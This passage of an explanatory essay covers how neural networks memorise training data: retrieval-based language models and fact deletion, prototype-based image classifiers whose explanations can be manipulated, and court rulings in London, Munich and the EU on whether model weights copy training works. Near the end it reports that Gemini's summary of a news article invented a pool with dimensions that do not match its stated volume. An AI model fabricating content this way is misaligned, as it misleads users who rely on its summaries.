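| Facts in biographies (FactScore) | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

On the third test, the model without lookup did far worse than the ordinary one, which is the best sign here that facts had moved out of the weights. But it still scored 27.4, well above zero, and on biographies it did better than the ordinary model even without lookup, so some factual knowledge evidently remained in the weights. Its general language skills were similar to the ordinary model's.

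The model is small, but its store has about 240 million entries, or 2.2 billion when it also covers a large sample of web text. The system also depends on good searches. Yair Feldman and colleagues traced most of its errors on one set of questions to retrieving the wrong entry and found that forcing a lookup before each answer improved scores by up to 9.3 points.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which the model keeps rare knowledge in a bank of extra weights and fetches a small part of it for each text. At the deepest of the bank's four levels, training updates a given part 65,536 times less often than the main weights, and with more similar material, so common text is less likely to overwrite rare facts. Larger banks gave better performance. But the bank, much like reserved memorisation neurons, holds learned numbers, so nobody can find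 a fact by reading its entries.

Readable entries are simple to delete in principle. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletion on a model of the kind Zhao and colleagues introduced. They made 12,228 deletions, removing each fact under all its known names, and then asked the model for it with lookup on and off. With lookup off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time.

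After deletion, the model with lookup on gave the answer 0.7% of the time with the original database, but 13.6% of the time with a database filled with near-equivalents. For example, deleting the capital of the United States leaves an entry naming Washington, D.C. as the seat of government. The 13.6% is a large remainder because the model had answered only about 33% of the questions correctly with that database before deletion, compared with about 46% with the original. The weights had hardly kept the facts, but the database contained them in more than one form.

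### Prototypes that people can look at

Some classifiers compare pictures with a limited set of learned prototypes instead of with every example. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet. Its prototypes stand for parts, so a tank might have one for tracks and another for a turret. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of similar networks without prototypes.

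*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes the procedure, which starts with an ordinary convolutional network turning a new picture into a grid of vectors. For each prototype, the program finds the closest vector in the grid and converts the distance between them into a similarity score. Each category's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. Every prototype corresponds to a patch of a real training picture, so the program can explain its result by showing that patch beside the matching part of the new picture.

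People may see no resemblance between the two patches. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) reproduces a case in which a related classifier gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to bird parts that look quite different to people. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced a bird classifier's prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars. The classifier still identified 85% of the birds correctly, but its explanations now showed parts of cars.

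That classifier shows that accuracy is no evidence that the displayed patches make sense. Because the researchers manipulated it on purpose, it doesn't show how often ordinary prototypes mislead. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026) defends prototypes as a natural form of explanation and cites a study in which prototypical parts helped people interpret a classifier. Both findings can be right, since an explanation may help people predict a network's answers without showing what the network measures.

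The same caution applies to the neighbours in a visual memory. If the program displays five stored pictures of tanks, those entries determined the label. The encoder's weights determine whether it matched them by their tracks, their paint or the mud around them, and the five pictures alone can't show which it used.

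## Do courts treat a trained model as a copy of its training data?

Researchers can score how much a model has memorised each picture on a scale from 0 to 1, but a judge has to decide yes or no whether the model's weights are a copy. Copyright law gives owners control over copies of their works, so if a file of weights counts as a copy, a company may need permission just to sell it or keep it on a server. This matters most when the company trained the model abroad, because the finished model may be the only thing the court can easily rule on.

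Courts in London and Munich have given opposite answers, and a third case is before the EU's highest court. All three cases concern generators or language models, not classifiers.

| Case | Works | Evidence from outputs | Does the model contain the works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI, London, November 2025 | Photographs from Getty's archive | Pictures said to resemble Getty's, some with its watermark | No |
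| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Lyrics by nine German artists | Lyrics in ChatGPT's answers | Yes |
| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Six pop compositions, without their lyrics | Generated tracks with the same melodies | Yes |
| Like Company v Google, EU Court of Justice, opinion of November 2026 | Articles from a Hungarian news site | One summary of one article | The Court's adviser wants it to reject the questions about training |

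### Stable Diffusion in the High Court

Getty Images accused Stability AI of taking millions of its pictures from the web to train Stable Diffusion. Wilkins (2025) reports in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that Getty dropped its main copyright claim before the trial ended. Getty had trouble proving that the training took place in the UK, or that the weights had ever copied or stored its pictures.

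That left a narrower claim, about importing and dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty had to show that Stability had brought the model into the UK or traded in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an infringing copy, and that Stability knew this or had reason to believe it. Justice Smith accepted that intangible software can be an article. But a model is an infringing copy only if it has at some point contained a copy of the works, even a temporary one, and she found that Stable Diffusion never had. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (paragraph 600).

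The judge used "store" in its strictest sense. Getty's pictures may have helped to set the weights, as each child's height helps to set a class's average, but that did not make the weights a copy.

Paragraph 600 is compatible with the experiments on Stable Diffusion if it is read as a finding about Getty's photographs. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini and colleagues got the generator to reproduce only 109 of the 350,000 training pictures they targeted, so a photograph picked at random from its training set has probably not been memorised. But paragraph 600 goes too far as a general description of the weights, because it is hard to see how a network could redraw those 109 pictures almost exactly if its weights held only general patterns.

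Some of the generator's pictures also carried Getty's watermark, and the judge found that a limited number of them infringed Getty's trade marks. The network must have learned the watermark from its training pictures. But because the watermark is a pattern shared by a great many photographs, reproducing it doesn't show that the network can reproduce any one of them.

The High Court's answer may not be final in England. Getty is asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, law firm Pinsent Masons' preview of the November 2026 hearing.

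### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

One week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that manages rights in musical works. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, GEMA had sued OpenAI for training ChatGPT on song lyrics without a licence. The court held that OpenAI infringed copyright both when its models memorised the lyrics and when ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers.

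In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń traces the first of these findings to Article 2 of a 2001 EU directive, which gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". Under such a broad definition, something people can't read, such as a compressed file, can still be a copy.

Lyrics are fairly easy for a court to judge. Anyone can compare the model's output with the original, and a long run of the same words in the same order is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Melodies are harder to judge because a generated song can be close to an existing one without matching it exactly.

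### Six melodies in a music generator

The same chamber of the Munich court considered a case about melodies in July 2026, so its two rulings are not independent. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose program turns short written instructions into songs. Conventus Law's account of the judgment lists the six compositions at issue, which include "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of recordings, but kept the finished model on servers in Germany.

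GEMA prompted the generator with a song's lyrics, its title and a style, but no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times without changing it, and submitted as evidence outputs whose melodies matched the originals.

The judges reasoned that if the original melody appeared in the output but not in the prompt, it must have come from the model. They accepted that lyrics limit a melody, because stressed syllables have to fall on stressed beats, but found that the same words can fit many melodies. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the result. The judges disagreed because repeating a prompt doesn't change the input, the weights or the resulting probabilities. They considered one matching output per song sufficient and refused to appoint an expert.

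Luck is a poor explanation for a match within 176 attempts. If each note of a melody had a one-in-five chance of being right, ten notes in a row would be right once in about 9.8 million attempts, and the chance of this happening within 176 attempts would be about one in 55,000. The true chance is higher because real notes aren't independent of each other and pop songs share many conventions, but the judges compared whole melodies, which are harder to match by luck than ten notes.

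Researchers have nevertheless used stricter tests. Carlini and colleagues looked for captions that repeatedly produced nearly the same picture, to avoid relying on one lucky result. Kowalczuk and colleagues checked that their search did not also produce pictures the generator had never memorised. A similar test of Suno's model would be to enter the lyrics of songs it had not trained on and count how often it produced the right melody. If it never did, the case for memorisation would be very strong.

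Suno also argued that its weights held only learned patterns and had no room for even 1% of the training data. That is a good argument against the claim that a model contains its whole training set, but GEMA's claim covered only six songs. The judges pointed to research linking memorisation to how often a work appears in training, an effect Suno had described for popular songs.

### Is a model like a JPEG?

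In deciding whether a memorised melody is a copy, the Munich judges considered a work memorised when the model's weights contain at least part of its content, beyond the patterns and correlations that training normally extracts. In the OpenAI case, they had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". They dropped the requirement of completeness for music because music generators discard fine detail by design. They held that the test depends on which parts of the work the model keeps, not how much of it.

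They compared the model to a progressive JPEG and an MP3. A progressive JPEG stores a picture in several passes from coarse to fine, so the information about any one spot is scattered through the file. An MP3 leaves out sounds that people wouldn't notice. Both are plainly copies, although neither keeps the original intact or in one place.

The comparison answers two common objections, that the model doesn't keep every detail and that nobody can point to where the song is stored. Experiments also support the idea that memorised material is scattered through a model. Kowalczuk and colleagues did not find a small group of weights that held a memorised picture, and Maini and colleagues found memorised labels spread over many layers.

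In other respects, a model is unlike a JPEG, which contains little besides one picture and shows it every time in any viewer. Suno's model produced the right melody only some of the time, using weights that also serve for every other song. Suno argued on similar grounds that a copy has to be stable, stored in a definite place and retrievable in any context. The judges replied that someone with full access to the weights could meet this condition, and that the law doesn't require repeatable playback anyway.

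The first reply is right about repeatability. The weights stay fixed, and attempts vary because the program makes random choices as it generates the song. Anyone who controls those choices can get the same song again. The reply is less convincing about storage at a definite place, because even researchers with full access to a generator's weights have had trouble finding where it holds a particular picture.

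GEMA also argued that Suno let the public call up the songs whenever they liked. The judges rejected this because people who may have to try 176 times can't call up a song at a time they choose. They still held that Suno communicated the songs to the public by offering a model that kept them ready for retrieval. Suno can appeal to the Munich Court of Appeal, and Conventus Law expected it to, partly over the definition of memorisation.

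### Advice to the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice of the European Union interprets EU law, including the directive that the Munich judges applied, for the courts of all member states. Its first case on generative AI came from Hungary. The news publisher Like Company claims that Google used its articles to train the language models behind the chatbot Gemini and reproduced them in Gemini's answers.

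Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose role is to give the judges independent advice before they decide, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the judges to declare the two questions about training inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on these articles. Like Company also relies on a special right of press publishers over online use, but Szpunar does not consider training an online use. His opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

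Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses training for completeness. He devotes a part to "the trained model in itself", under a heading which states that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. This doesn't amount to calling the finished model a copy, because the heading would be true even if the only copies were those a company made while preparing its training data. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The press release mentions his view that EU law generally permits training, but doesn't report a view on whether the weights contain works.

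The evidence in the case would have been a poor basis for deciding that question. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes Like Company's only example, Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article mentioned no pool, and those dimensions give a volume of 1,875 cubic metres. The summary is therefore clearer evidence of fabrication than of memorization.

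Even an accurate summary of an article would be weak evidence that the weights contain it, because Gemini can fetch web pages while it answers. Testing the weights alone would require turning that feature off.

Szpunar's advice concerns Gemini's answers, but one part of it is relevant to memorisation. He stresses that the press publishers' right covers the way an article is written, not the facts it reports. If courts applied the same distinction to weights, a language model would not contain a copy of a biography just because it had memorised Napoleon's birthplace, and a classifier would not contain a copy of an odd photograph just because it had memorised the photograph's label, "tank".

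### Do the rulings disagree about how models work?

Much of the apparent conflict between the London and Munich rulings comes from differences in the evidence. Getty couldn't show that the weights had stored its photographs, while GEMA had outputs that matched particular lyrics and melodies. The six songs in the Suno case are also well known, so a large collection of recordings probably contains several versions of each, whereas many photographs in an archive may appear only once. Networks memorise duplicated examples far more readily, so Stable Diffusion could lack nearly all of Getty's pictures while Suno's model held all six melodies.

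The legal tests may differ less than the results do. Justice Smith required the model to have contained a copy at some point, and the Munich judges found that Suno's model did contain copies. An English court with GEMA's evidence could apply Justice Smith's test and still ask whether a melody recoverable from the weights is a copy. Paragraph 600 makes it doubtful that Justice Smith would have said yes, because a memorised melody is also something the weights have "learnt" in training.

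The two courts differ about models as well as about law. The London judge treated everything in the weights as learned patterns, while the Munich judges distinguished ordinary patterns from works that the model had incorporated. Experiments support the Munich view on the main point, since networks do keep details of some examples that they would not have learned from others. But the experiments don't show the clean boundary that the Munich test seems to depend on. When Bernstein and colleagues tried to separate shared directions in the weights from those used for memorised examples, the result depended on which pictures they averaged over. The test worked in the Suno case because the melodies were recognisable in the output. It would be much harder to apply to a model that reproduced only four notes of a song, or only its chord sequence.

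*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the OpenAI ruling, objects that a model's ability to reproduce a work doesn't mean it stores the work in the sense that matters. The post cites Morris and colleagues' estimate that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight, which gives a model with a billion weights room for roughly 450 megabytes, far less than its training data. The figure does little to help OpenAI, because 450 megabytes would hold the lyrics of 225,000 songs if each took up two kilobytes.

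The post also argues, more convincingly, that memorised text depends on many weights acting together and on the model's general ability with language. A model that has learned German grammar and the conventions of pop lyrics needs to store much less about a given song, so the part specific to that song may be small and meaningless on its own. Whether that part, together with all the shared weights, is a "reproduction" depends on what the word means. Okoń raises this question about what he calls a "probabilistic, non-perceptible encoding", and further experiments won't answer it. The Munich judges left open whether the weights were copies under American law, which they applied to Suno's training in the United States.

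In a case about an image classifier, the first obstacle would be proving that the model contains a copy. GEMA could enter a prompt and compare the output with the original song. ResNet-50 outputs class scores, not images, so someone who wanted to show that it contained a particular photograph would have to reconstruct the photograph from the weights. Haim and colleagues reconstructed training images only from very small networks, and nobody has done it for a classifier trained on all of ImageNet.
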